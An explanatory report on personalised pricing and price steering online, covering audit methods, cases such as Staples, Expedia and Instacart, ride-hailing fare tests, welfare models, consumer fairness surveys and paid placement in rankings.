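The cleanest way for the app to learn these percentages is a random price test. If it varies the fee at random and records who still orders, it can work out which characteristics go with indifference to price. The test produces the data needed for personalised pricing, though it is not itself personalised pricing. The app may also run such a test only to find a better single price for everyone.

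The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection regulator, has examined the tools companies sell for these purposes. FTC staff (2025) found that some tools record how far a shopper scrolls, which product names the mouse highlights and what the shopper leaves in the cart. A seller could treat sorting products from cheapest to most expensive as a sign of a tight budget. It could also guess that someone who pays for fast delivery of infant formula is a rushed parent who cares less about price. A ranking tool can use the same profile, and FTC staff describe a hypothetical shop that shows new parents more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results.

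### How an audit works

One way to test for price discrimination and steering is to have two people search for the same thing at the same time and compare their results. The results may also differ because an item has just sold out, because two data centres are not synchronised, or because the shop is running a random test. Hannak and colleagues duplicate one of the requests to measure how much results differ for these other reasons.

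To find out whether a shop treats Safari users differently, for example, auditors send one request from Safari and two from Firefox at the same moment. The two Firefox requests are identical, so any difference between their results is noise. If the Firefox results differ from each other on 2 percent of prices, and from the Safari results on 7 percent, the browser accounts for about 5 percentage points. The method gives a rate, so it can't show whether any single difference is due to the browser or to noise. The auditors therefore repeat the searches many times over several days. They also send all requests from the same area and to the same data centre.

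One measure of price steering is a version of NDCG, a measure of list quality, that uses each item's price in place of its relevance. A list scores higher when expensive items are near the top. The first two places have equal weight, and later places count for less. With hotels at €200, €100 and €60, a list scores 1 with the most expensive first and 0.85 with the cheapest first. If one group's lists score higher than the control group's by more than the noise, the site is showing that group more expensive items.

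### Amazon, Staples and Orbitz

In 2000, a regular Amazon customer deleted the cookies on his computer and saw the price of a DVD fall. Amazon appeared to be charging existing customers more than new ones. The company replied that it had been testing random discounts, and refunded people who had paid more than the average price. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said the company had never tested prices based on customer demographics and never would.

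Hannak and colleagues describe the Amazon case as an algorithm that personalised prices for frequent shoppers, while Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius are more cautious. Their caution seems right. If a shop assigns random prices by cookie, a customer who deletes the cookie gets a new price, which may well be lower. One customer's experience therefore fits Amazon's explanation as well as it fits the suspicion of personalised pricing. However, Bezos's denial covered demographics and left out purchase history, which was what worried customers. The case shows that prices differed, but not that personal data determined them.

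The evidence against the office supplier Staples is much stronger. In 2012 *The Wall Street Journal* found that the Staples website charged visitors different prices depending on their location, which the site inferred from their internet address. Staples charged less if a competitor had a shop within 20 miles. Shipping costs did not explain the differences, and Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this the first hard evidence of an online shop adapting prices to its customers. People in poorer areas paid more on average, apparently because they tended to live further from competing shops and not because Staples looked at income. The only visitor data used to set these prices was a rough location shared by thousands of other people.

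According to The Conversation, the same newspaper reported that the travel site Orbitz showed more expensive hotels to Mac users. This was steering based on personal data, namely the visitor's type of computer. Orbitz stopped doing this after a month, according to Hannak and colleagues.

Researchers then began to search more systematically. *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet* reported signs of both price discrimination and price steering, which it called "search discrimination". For *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, the same team (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2013) gave 340 people a browser extension that collected prices as they shopped. According to Hannak and colleagues, the differences the team found depended mostly on location, and this research lacked the duplicate requests needed to separate personalisation from noise.

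### Sixteen shops and travel sites in 2014

Hannak and colleagues tested ten large US retailers and six travel sites in the spring of 2014. They first recruited 300 people, 100 each for general shopping, hotels and rental cars. Each person's browser, with its existing cookies, ran 20 searches on each site. A server sent each search twice more at the same time without cookies, once for comparison and once as a control.

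The researchers found signs of personalisation on nine of the 16 sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5 percent of products had inconsistent prices, but some of the differences were large. One user saw a price of $633 for a hotel that cost $565 in both other searches. On the sites with notable differences, the real users saw higher prices than the controls on average. The researchers could not tell which characteristics were responsible, because real people differ in too many ways.

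They therefore created fake accounts that differed in a single respect, such as the browser or whether the user was logged in. For a week, some accounts also clicked on or reserved only the cheapest or only the dearest hotels and cars. Most of these experiments revealed nothing, but a few did:

| Site | What made the difference | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | About 5 percent of hotels had other prices, on average $12 lower and labelled "Members Only" |
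| Travelocity | Using an Apple mobile device | About 5 percent of hotels were about $15 cheaper, without any label |
| Home Depot | Using a mobile browser | Mobile users saw dearer products, and Android users paid about $0.41 more on 6 percent of products |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | A random group linked to the cookie | Some groups saw dearer hotels near the top |
| Priceline | Past clicks and reservations | The order changed, but with no link to price |

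Cheaptickets, Orbitz and Travelocity used information about the visitor to offer lower prices. Home Depot steered mobile users towards more expensive products, but Hannak and colleagues concede that this may be an accidental result of running separate websites for phones and computers. Priceline clearly used people's history but did not steer them towards more expensive hotels.

Expedia's experiment shows how a random test can look like personalisation. At first, the control account's results never matched those of its duplicate but perfectly matched those of unrelated accounts. The researchers found that the site was using cookies to sort visitors into three groups. An account whose cookies were deleted after every search landed in the three groups 62, 21 and 9 percent of the time, and the remaining results matched no group. According to Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search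 results to maximize profits* (2014), such tests may help a site learn whether people book more expensive hotels when they appear at the top.

Hannak and colleagues conclude that Expedia steered a subset of users towards more expensive hotels. Their own figures suggest that it was most users, because the two larger groups saw more expensive hotels at the top, and it would be just as accurate to say that a small group saw cheaper ones. Expedia confirmed the tests. It denied price discrimination on rental cars but could not explain the differences found there in the experiment with real users.

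### What the FTC learned from pricing intermediaries

Auditors study prices from the outside, but in July 2024 the FTC used its legal power to demand documents from eight companies that sell pricing tools to other businesses. In January 2025, its staff published initial findings from six of them, including Mastercard, McKinsey and Accenture. Together the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, travel companies and sports-betting sites.

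Some tools only set prices for whole groups of shops, while others can track an individual's behaviour and decide which promotions to offer them. In one of the staff's examples, a pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion for diet supplements because they would probably buy the supplements anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers. The logic is the same as in the delivery example, but the pharmacy uses a coupon instead of a different listed price. Several of the companies told the FTC that their tools raise clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent.

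The study shows that such tools exist and that businesses buy them, but not that any particular customer paid a personalised price. The staff's cases are hypothetical, some of the companies objected that their tools don't set individual prices, and staff were still studying the effects on prices. The FTC's press release nevertheless announced that details such as location and browser history "can be frequently used" to target individuals with different prices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected to publishing early impressions with "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". His description fits the evidence on prices, but is less fair to the evidence on what the tools can do.

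### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, a US company that delivers groceries from other companies' shops, bought the pricing-software firm Eversight in 2022. It began offering retailers tests of individual prices in 2023, according to Carroll, a reporter for the news site Quartz. On an earnings call in 2024, Instacart's chief executive said its pricing algorithms help find out which product categories customers are more sensitive about. That statement was about products, not individual people, but customers could not know what determined the prices they saw.

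In September 2025, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and two advocacy groups ran a test with 437 volunteers. The volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart baskets at the same time, each from one of five Safeway or Target stores. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) analyzes results from 193 of them, because many of the others sent incomplete or incorrect screenshots.

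Seventy-four percent of the items tested had more than one price. The highest price for these items was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23 percent. At one shop in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Totals for the same basket differed by about 7 percent on average. In Seattle, the lowest total was $114.34 and the highest was $123.93.

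The researchers had largely ruled out time and delivery costs, since everyone shopped at the same time and most chose to collect their groceries. Location did not explain the price differences, because 14 people in one conference room got similar results to those shopping from home. The researchers also found no significant effect of age, sex, race, income or previous use of Instacart on price.

The test shows that Instacart charged people different prices, but not that it used personal data to do so. Most volunteers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item, as one would expect from random test groups like Expedia's. Grouping customers by personal data could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show how Instacart assigned people to groups. The lack of a link to age or income is better evidence for random assignment. But 193 people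 in five shops are too few to reveal small effects, and the researchers knew much less about the volunteers than Instacart did. They had no data on the Safeway shoppers' previous use of Instacart.

Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to price tests at random, that it used no personal or demographic data, and that ten retailers took part. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how high that charge should be.

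Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. It multiplied Instacart's estimate of such a family's yearly grocery bill by the 7 percent gap, so the figure compares a family that always pays the highest total with one that always pays the lowest. If Instacart reassigned customers at random in each short test, as its statement suggests, the gap would mostly even out over a year.

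On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced that it was ending the programme (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same shop would see the same prices. They could still pay different amounts, because Instacart is keeping promotions and discounts, and it had told the researchers that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide on those.

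### Uber and Lyft in 2026

Consumer Reports ran a similar test on the two largest US ride-hailing companies in March and April 2026. According to its *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, most of the 174 volunteers checked fares on 30 routes without booking, usually within six minutes of each other and often within the same minute. Every route had at least two groups of prices, and the median gap between the lowest and highest group was 42.4 percent. An earlier press release from Consumer Reports (2026) put the median at about 50 percent. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people got 29 different prices, with the highest more than double the lowest.

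Both the base fare and the discount varied. In Atlanta, 37 people checked the same Lyft ride at 8:26 p.m. Some got a base fare of about $12.93 and the others $14.99. After discounts, the prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. In Phoenix, 18 people who checked an Uber ride at 5:47 p.m. saw base fares between about $55 and $60, but final prices between $41.21 and $56.96.

Both companies admit that they use personal data for promotions, for example to win back people who have stopped using the app. The discounts are therefore the best evidence of personalised prices in the test, though this evidence depends on the companies' own admission. Nobody could tell from the fares alone which data mattered, and neither company gave a full list of the data it uses.

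For base fares, the test shows only that prices differed. Uber and Lyft deny personalising base fares, and Consumer Reports doesn't dispute that, although it doubts that market forces explain all the differences. Uber says that fares change almost every second and that imprecise location signals can make phones lying side by side seem up to 32 feet apart. The test did not control for the supply of drivers, the route or the pick-up time. Even the two base fares in Atlanta could differ because the price changed during that minute. To rule this out, a test would need identical requests from duplicate accounts, as in the 2014 audit.

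Lyft also suggested that dozens of people checking the same route might have raised the fare by doing so. Christo Wilson, a co-author of the 2014 audit, found it implausible that so few people could affect the fare so dramatically away from rush-hour hotspots.

Some discounts also saved customers nothing. One Uber rider saw a fare of $65.95 next to a crossed-out $82.08, while 40 others on the route saw almost exactly the same fare. Consumer Reports considers 12.4 percent of the advertised discounts fake. Uber replied that a crossed-out price next to a phrase such as "Fares lower than usual" only compares the fare with past ones. In 2025, Instacart had similarly charged everyone $4.99 for the same ketchup but shown them crossed-out prices ranging from $5.29 to $5.59, which changed how good the deal looked.

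### What a negative result is worth

Most documented cases of prices that clearly depended on personal data involve location, device, membership or promotions. None of these studies found a shop raising someone's listed price because a model predicted they would pay more. That is weak evidence that this practice doesn't happen, because the available tests could easily miss it.

An auditor can only find differences that depend on something the test varies. Hannak and colleagues acknowledge that they can show that a site personalises but not that it doesn't, and they could not explain some of the differences that real users saw on sites such as Sears and Newegg. Their fake customers had a week of history, while a real customer may have ten years. They also left out coupons, so they would miss a shop that lists the same price for everyone but emails each customer a different coupon. Sites change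 their methods, so finding no personalisation in 2014 is weak evidence that a site doesn't personalise today.

Suppose someone thinks it 50 percent likely that a shop personalises its prices, and a test would detect this 30 percent of the time. If the test finds nothing and never gives false alarms, the probability falls only to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 41 percent.

With a test that would detect it 90 percent of the time, the probability would fall to 9 percent. A negative result is therefore stronger evidence when researchers have searched thoroughly where the practice is likely to occur. For example, many travellers suspect that airlines raise fares for people who repeatedly look at the same flight. Hannak and colleagues cite a study that searched the websites of 25 major airlines for price discrimination and found none, which is stronger evidence than a lack of reports.

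Personalised listed prices may also really be rare. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that some sellers lack the data or technology to set them precisely, and that others fear angering customers. Mistakes also cost sellers more in pricing than in advertising. A football fan who gets an advert for a hockey stick will probably ignore it, but a customer who sees too high a price may buy elsewhere.

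## Whether personalised prices are unfair: the arguments and the surveys

When surveys describe personalised prices, most people object to them, though they tend to accept student discounts. Anyone arguing against personalised pricing therefore has to explain why it is worse than a student discount. Critics give three main reasons: buyers who are alike should pay the same price for the same thing, buyers gave their data for another purpose, and buyers can neither see the price difference nor avoid it.

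Miller complains in *What Do We Worry About When We Worry About Price Discrimination?* that debates often treat price discrimination as a single concern, although the practices and the data behind them vary. It helps to test each objection on four cases: a student discount, a supermarket loyalty card, a hotel site that charges Apple users more, and a shop that charges its regular customers more.

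### The same price for everyone

Owens (2026), who heads the US campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, told a Senate subcommittee that Americans deserve fair pricing and that charging people different prices based on personal data directly violates this principle. The Laboratorium's *A Brief Note on Price Discrimination* (2009) offers a reason for the principle: commerce seems to come with an implicit promise that "everyone's money is equal", and a seller who ignores the customer's identity cannot act on racism or other personal dislikes.

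On its own, this premise would make too many price differences unfair. A student and an office worker who watch the same film get the same thing, so the student discount would be as unfair as the surcharge for Apple users, and so would the loyalty card discount. Defenders of the student discount can answer that students have less money on average, so they aren't equal buyers. But the hotel site could say the same about people who don't own expensive computers. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that some students are rich, and that a seller with enough data could charge them more. Anyone who supports the discount because students are poor should welcome that, but many would probably find it worse.

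Differences in income don't justify charging regular customers more, because regular customers are not necessarily richer than others, only less likely to leave.

Elegido (2011) argues in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination* that a fair price does not become unjust merely because somebody else pays less. This is persuasive for a cinema with a standard price and a student price. It is harder to apply when a seller sets each price by what the buyer will tolerate, because there may be no standard price to judge it against.

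### Reused data and hidden prices

The complaint about data separates the cases better. A student shows a card to get the discount, so the information is used as the student expects. An Apple user's browser identifies the computer so that the page displays properly, and the hotel site then uses this information to raise the price. Regular customers gave the shop their order history by ordering. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, many consumers don't know that shops collect such data, and it is up to them to protect themselves.

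Loyalty cards fall in between, because shoppers knowingly exchange their purchase records for discounts but may not expect the shop to use those records to decide who gets smaller discounts. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026), support for loyalty programmes drops steeply when people learn how they use their data.

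However, this objection is to how sellers use data, and only indirectly to the price. It applies equally to a shop that secretly uses someone's order history to lower the price, but not to a market trader who guesses a customer's wealth from their shoes.

The remaining premise concerns secrecy and choice. Hedges (2026), a witness at the same Senate hearing, said that buyers in a market economy need to be able to compare prices and switch to a better offer, and that opaque personalised prices prevent this. The student discount is visible, although most people can't get it. Anyone can get a loyalty card, although customers rarely see how large other people's discounts are. The Apple surcharge is hidden, but anyone who knows about it can easily avoid it. Regular customers can avoid their surcharge only by shopping elsewhere or disguising themselves as new customers.

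Moriarty (2021), in *Why Online Personalized Pricing is Unfair*, argues that sellers who personalise prices compete unfairly for the gain from trade. If a product costs the seller €2 and a buyer values it at €10, the sale creates €8 of value, which the price divides between them. Moriarty says sellers should either disclose the practice or stop, which implies that secrecy is a large part of the problem.

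Secrecy seems the most convincing of the three reasons, because buyers normally protect themselves by comparing prices. It matters especially for regular customers, whom the shop charges more because it expects them not to compare. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since a person who sees the surcharge and has no other seller to turn to may feel just as badly treated.

### When personal prices help buyers

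Economists generally view price discrimination more favourably, because it can bring in buyers whom a single price would exclude. Suppose each unit costs a seller €2, and two people might buy one unit each. The seller knows the most that each would pay. A buyer's surplus is that maximum minus the price.

| The most each buyer would pay | Pricing | Prices paid | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
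|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 and €5 | Best single price | €10 (one sale) | €8 | €0 | €8 |
| €10 and €5 | Personal prices | €10 and €5 | €11 | €0 | €11 |
| €10 and €7 | Best single price | €7 (two sales) | €10 | €3 | €13 |
| €10 and €7 | Personal prices | €10 and €7 | €13 | €0 | €13 |

Suppose one buyer would pay up to €10, another would pay up to €5, and each unit costs the seller €2. A single price of €10 earns a profit of €8, while a single price of €5 earns €6, so the seller charges €10 and the second buyer goes without. With personalised prices, the seller can also sell to the second buyer at €5, and the first buyer still pays €10. The second buyer gets the product but no surplus, because €5 is the most they would pay. At €4 they would be €1 better off, and the seller would still earn €2 more than with the single price.

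If one buyer will pay up to €10 and another up to €7, the seller's most profitable single price is €7, and both already buy at that price. Charging each buyer a personalised price adds no sales and only moves €3 from the first buyer to the seller.

If the second buyer would pay at most v, the seller prefers the lower single price when

2(v − 2) > 8, or v > 6.

Personal prices therefore bring in a new buyer when v is between €2 and €6. Above €6, they only make the first buyer pay more. Someone who sees two different prices cannot tell which case applies without knowing what the seller would otherwise have charged.

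Elegido makes the stronger claim that many products could not exist unless sellers charged buyers different prices. Suppose the seller in the first example must also spend €10 on equipment. A single price earns €8, so nobody would start the business, but personal prices earn €11 and cover the cost. Elegido adds that in many such cases the seller's return is no higher than average.

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that price discrimination must bring in many new buyers to make society better off, and that even then, buyers willing to pay more will often lose. More finely personalised prices tend to move more of the surplus from buyers to sellers. Competition can have the opposite effect, because sellers may undercut each other for the customers who care most about price.

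The technology industry association CCIA argues that personalised prices in practice mostly resemble discounts. A shop that is unsure what a customer will pay often prices below its best guess to avoid losing the sale, and the customers who respond most to price often have lower incomes. But people also accept high prices because they have nowhere else to shop, as in the Staples case, where customers in poorer areas paid more.

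An earlier general model favoured personal prices over a single price on ethical grounds, but Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?*, found that this result depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the model.

### An experiment with real customers

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, measured the effects of personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, a website that employers pay to find staff. In September 2015 the site quoted about 7,900 new business customers one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra used the responses to predict how customers would react to any price, given the details they gave at registration, such as their state, job type and employee benefits.

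The site was charging $99 at the time. Dubé and Misra calculated that the most profitable single price was $327, and that the most profitable personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. The seller would earn 19 percent more with personal prices than with the best single price, but the buyers' total surplus would fall by 25 percent. For each potential customer, the seller would gain about $7.60 and buyers would lose about $23.80. About 12 percent of potential customers would buy under either scheme, so this resembles the example in which personal prices bring in no new buyers.

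However, the losses were very uneven. Sixty-three percent of customers would get a price below $327. Small companies with part-time staff were the most likely to gain, and larger ones with generous benefits were the most likely to lose. Giving enough extra weight to the buyers who get the least out of the service makes personalised prices preferable.

ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499, partly because they feared annoying customers. With personalised prices capped at $499, customers would lose only 2 percent of their surplus compared with a single price of $327, while ZipRecruiter would still earn 8 percent more. Most of the harm to customers therefore came from charging a few of them very high prices.

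Limiting the seller's data did not reliably protect buyers. Buyers were almost $1 worse off on average when the seller could use only data on employee benefits than when it could also use the type of company and the number of jobs on offer. Still, none of the 62 combinations of data that Dubé and Misra examined left buyers as well off in total as the best single price.

These comparisons depend on the price that customers would otherwise have paid. All the personal prices were higher than the $99 that ZipRecruiter was charging, so the 63 percent gained only in comparison with a price that the site had never charged everyone. Shortly after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its base price to $249. Later in 2015, it tested personal prices of up to $499 against single prices of $99 and $249. The personal prices brought in $41.59 per potential customer, compared with $37.79 for the $249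 price, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Dubé and Misra estimate that buyers' surplus was 11 percent lower under the personal prices than under the $249 price.

A price that is the same for everyone can also be high. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes a ride-hailing platform on which drivers bid for each trip. Researchers calculated that if the platform set a uniform price instead, its profits would nearly triple and riders would lose a third of their welfare, because the platform would start to use its market power.

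### Buyers who mind paying more than others

These calculations leave out any annoyance at paying more than someone else. Su and Li (2026), in *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms*, include it in a model of a platform with no competitors. A buyer who pays more than others gets

U = v − p_H − γ(p_H − p_L),

where v is what the purchase is worth to the buyer, p_H the price they pay and p_L the lower price that others pay. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they mind the difference.

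If γ is 0.5 and the buyer who would pay €7 does so, the buyer who would pay €10 will now pay at most €9, since 10 − 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. That buyer still loses €3 compared with a single price of €7, but only €2 of this goes to the seller, and the other €1 is annoyance that benefits nobody.

Su and Li's platform also charges the sellers who use it. When a diner leaves a delivery app in annoyance, the app loses the restaurant's fee as well as the diner's. The more a platform earns from restaurants, the more reason it has to keep diners' prices close together. With γ at 0.5, their formula implies that the price gap between the two kinds of diner narrows by about 17 cents for each extra euro the platform charges restaurants. If diners didn't mind paying more than others, the gap would not depend on the restaurants' fee.

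This mechanism is plausible, but the real examples are weak evidence for it. Su and Li argue that Takeaway.com, part of the same company as Just Eat, charges diners a flat rate because it earns more from restaurants than Uber Eats does. Yet the commissions they quote for delivered orders overlap, at 20 to 25 percent for Takeaway.com and about 15 to 30 percent for Uber Eats. They also infer that Booking.com personalises prices more than Expedia because its prices change about 22 percent faster, but the faster changes may reflect demand.

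In their simulations, equal prices always produced more total surplus than openly different ones, although only buyers willing to pay more gained. Hidden price differences did less harm than visible ones because they annoyed nobody. This result depends on the model counting unfairness only as a feeling. If Hedges and Moriarty are right, hiding the difference makes the practice worse, which the model cannot represent.

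### Two Dutch surveys

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed two representative samples of Dutch adults about personalised prices in 2016. In April they surveyed 1,233 people, avoiding the word "discrimination" because it might have influenced the answers. They told respondents that web shops can use data such as a visitor's country or the time of the visit, so two people who visit the same shop at the same moment may see different prices for the same product.

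More than 80 percent of respondents found personalised prices unfair and unacceptable to some degree, and 72 percent favoured a ban. When the question described a discount based on a person's online behaviour, about 65 percent found it unacceptable. Calling it a discount made only a small difference, though the comparison is imperfect because the second question also mentioned tracking the websites people had visited.

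Respondents objected about as much when they would receive the discount themselves as when other people would, so self-interest doesn't seem to explain the opposition. Somewhat more respondents worried about not noticing price changes (65 percent) than about paying more than others (56 percent), which fits the argument about secrecy. But 57 percent said they had never experienced personalised prices, so many were judging a practice they knew only from the description.

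In November, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked 1,202 people about 15 specific practices on a scale from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable). Net acceptability is the percentage who chose 6 or 7 minus the percentage who chose 1 or 2. It ranged from +32 for a supermarket loyalty card to −75 for a hotel site that charges Apple users more. Forty-four percent chose 6 or 7 for the loyalty card, compared with 2 percent for the Apple surcharge.

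Men, younger people and people with more education or income were more accepting of the 15 practices overall. The result for income is surprising, because richer people have the most reason to expect higher prices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that richer people may care less about the money.

### What makes a price seem unfair

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, give a general account of these judgements. They interviewed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone in 1984 and 1985. One question described a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents called this unfair.

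They explain the answers by a reference transaction, the terms people regard as normal, such as the usual price. Buyers feel entitled to those terms, and people consider the seller entitled to its usual profit. People therefore accept a price rise that protects that profit, but not one that exploits buyers' greater need. When a grocer's wholesale cost for lettuce rose by 30 cents, 79 percent accepted a 30-cent increase in the shop price. People judge falling costs differently, and about half of respondents let a table maker keep all the savings when its costs fell.

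People also mind a loss more than a missed gain. When a popular car was in short supply, 71 percent thought it unfair for a dealer to charge $200 above the list price. Only 42 percent objected when a dealer stopped giving a $200 discount, although customers paid $200 more in both cases.

The question closest to personalised pricing was about a landlord who learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and is unlikely to move. The landlord then raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned, which 91 percent of respondents called unfair. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people find it exceptionally offensive when a seller deliberately exploits one person's dependence. If so, charging regular customers more because they are unlikely to leave should be among the least popular forms of personalised pricing. The Dutch survey did not include this case, but several of its other cases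 test this explanation.

| Practice in the Dutch survey | Net acceptability | What the account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Discount with a supermarket loyalty card | +32 | Acceptable, a gain from the usual price |
| Student discount | +27 | Acceptable, for the same reason |
| Discount for buying five bottles of soda | +17 | Acceptable, for the same reason |
| Market trader charges less to people who look poor | −22 | Acceptable, for the same reason |
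| Holiday cottages dearer in school holidays | −25 | Unfair, unless people see it as normal |
| Umbrellas dearer when it rains, with plenty in stock | −47 | Unfair, exploits need |
| Supermarket dearer in streets with high rents | −48 | Acceptable, covers a cost |
| Airline tickets dearer when the plane is nearly full | −56 | Unfair, unless people see it as normal |
| McDonald's dearer at an airport, at the same cost | −58 | Unfair, exploits lack of choice |
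| Hotel site charges Apple users more | −75 | Unfair, a loss based on who the buyer is |

The account fits the results at both ends of the table well. The umbrella case repeats the snow shovel case, and it made little difference whether the shop had plenty of umbrellas or was almost sold out (−47 and −44). An economist would see more reason to raise the price when the shop was almost sold out, because a higher price saves the last umbrellas for those who want them most.

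The supermarket example is where earlier findings most clearly fail to predict the Dutch responses. Kahneman and colleagues found that 62 percent would let a landlord charge more in one of two otherwise identical buildings because its foundation had cost more, so the Dutch respondents should have accepted higher supermarket prices where rents are high. Perhaps they compared those prices with the ones at the chain's cheaper branches. The wording may also have mattered, since this example and the Apple surcharge were the only two that mentioned both higher and lower prices, and both were poorly received.

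The market trader poses a different problem, because the trader only lowers prices, and does so for people who seem to need it. Respondents may have disliked the trader judging people by appearance, or thought that everyone else was paying for the discounts. Either way, describing a price as a discount isn't enough to make it acceptable.

Kahneman and colleagues also expected people to get used to almost any stable practice, because people judge fairness against what seems normal, which is not necessarily what is just. The popularity of loyalty cards in the Netherlands fits this. But airlines and holiday parks have varied their prices for decades, and respondents still disliked this. Complaints about personalised prices may therefore not fade with time.

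Whether people object to a higher price can depend heavily on who receives the extra money. When a shop auctioned its last popular doll before Christmas, 74 percent of the Canadians objected, but only 21 percent did when the proceeds went to UNICEF. Economists calculating total surplus count a euro of profit the same as a euro saved by a buyer, but these respondents evidently did not.

### Polls from 2026

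Recent polls, mostly of Americans, show about as much opposition as the Dutch surveys did, though the questions differed. Groundwork Collaborative and the polling group Data for Progress found in May 2026 that nearly 80 percent of US voters thought it unfair to set prices using personal data. Groundwork also reports that 72 percent would accept smaller discounts on average if everyone got the same price. If they mean it, many people would give up some money for equal prices, a preference not counted in the usual calculations of buyers' surplus. But Groundwork campaigns against personalised pricing, and nobody in the poll had to give up a discount.

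Most voters also now expect surveillance pricing to raise their grocery bills. The polling firm GBAO (2026) put the figure at 68 percent in a survey for a US grocery workers' union that wants to ban the practice. Only 5 percent expected lower prices, according to Gizmodo's *Majority of Americans Support Ban on Surveillance Pricing and Electronic Shelf Labels*.

Awareness remains low despite the publicity about Instacart's price tests. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026) found that 78 percent of likely voters in Colorado supported a ban on using such data to set prices or wages, but nearly three-quarters had heard little or nothing about the practice. In focus groups run by the same campaign group, people knew little about surveillance pricing but objected immediately after a short explanation (*Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research*, 2026). Opinions formed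 this quickly depend heavily on how the practice is explained.

Talker Research found less one-sided opinions when it asked 2,000 Americans about online shops that use personal data to set different prices. Sixty-two percent were concerned, but only 29 percent were very concerned. Thirty percent thought such pricing could be fairer and 33 percent thought it would be about as fair, according to Manchester Times' *Is ‘surveillance pricing’ the next retail nightmare?*. That leaves at most 37 percent who thought it less fair, far below the figures from campaign groups, so some respondents were evidently concerned about the practice without being sure it was unfair.

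The most useful new evidence concerns which data people will tolerate. In Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), 2,183 US adults chose which reasons for giving ride-hailing customers different discounts were acceptable:

| Reason for different discounts | Share who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Habits, such as how often someone uses the service | 52% |
| Membership of other loyalty programmes | 45% |
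| Being a local resident | 27% |
| Destination, such as an expensive hotel or a motel | 16% |
| Paying with a business or a personal card | 11% |
| Other personal data, such as sex, income or device | 9% |
| No reason is acceptable | 18% |

This pattern resembles the Dutch one from ten years earlier, with loyalty near the top and devices at the bottom. Only 18 percent rejected every difference, while 80 percent of voters in Groundwork's poll agreed that every customer should pay the same price for the same item. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since one asked about discounts and the other about prices. But many people who support equal prices in general probably accept some exceptions.

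The 52 percent who accept discounts based on habits may have had different discounts in mind, because they were not told whether frequent or infrequent riders would get the larger one. Many respondents probably imagined a reward for regular customers, but Uber and Lyft also use discounts to win back people who have stopped riding. Asking about the two kinds of discount separately would show whether people accept the use of their habits in general or only when it rewards loyalty.

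## Paid placement and self-preferencing in recommendations

Platforms also earn money by selling positions in a list or by giving good positions to their own products. Some items then come first for reasons unrelated to how well they suit users, even if every user pays the same price for each item.

### Four kinds of promotion

The most familiar kind of paid placement is the labelled advert, where a provider pays for a slot, often per click, and the platform marks the entry "Sponsored" or something similar.

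A provider can also pay to move an item up within the ordinary results, as restaurants do on Just Eat. The item's position then depends on both relevance and payment. Unless the platform labels it, the item looks like any other result.

Some providers give up part of their income instead of paying a fee. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, musicians accept a lower royalty in return for more exposure. Restaurants make the same trade when they agree to a higher commission for a better position. This may suit a band without an advertising budget, but bands compete for a limited amount of listening. Suppose one of ten equally popular bands accepts a 30 percent lower royalty and gets 50 percent more plays. Its income rises by 5 percent, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. If all ten accept and people listen no more than before, each band gets its old number of plays and earns 30 percent less.

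In self-preferencing, a platform ranks its own products above rivals' in a way that quality and relevance do not explain. The platform profits from the sale itself, so nobody has to pay it for the position. Self-preferencing can overlap with paid placement. For example, Amazon also puts its own brands in advert slots.

A platform may have a reason to favour products it doesn't own. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, show that unequal commissions are enough. A platform that maximises its own income ranks items by

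commission rate × price × chance of a sale.

Suppose a booking site lists two hotels that both cost €100. Guests book Hotel A 5 percent of the times it is shown, and it pays the site a 15 percent commission, so the site expects to earn €0.75 each time it shows Hotel A. Guests book Hotel B only 4 percent of the time, but it pays 20 percent, so the site expects €0.80 and ranks the less popular hotel higher.

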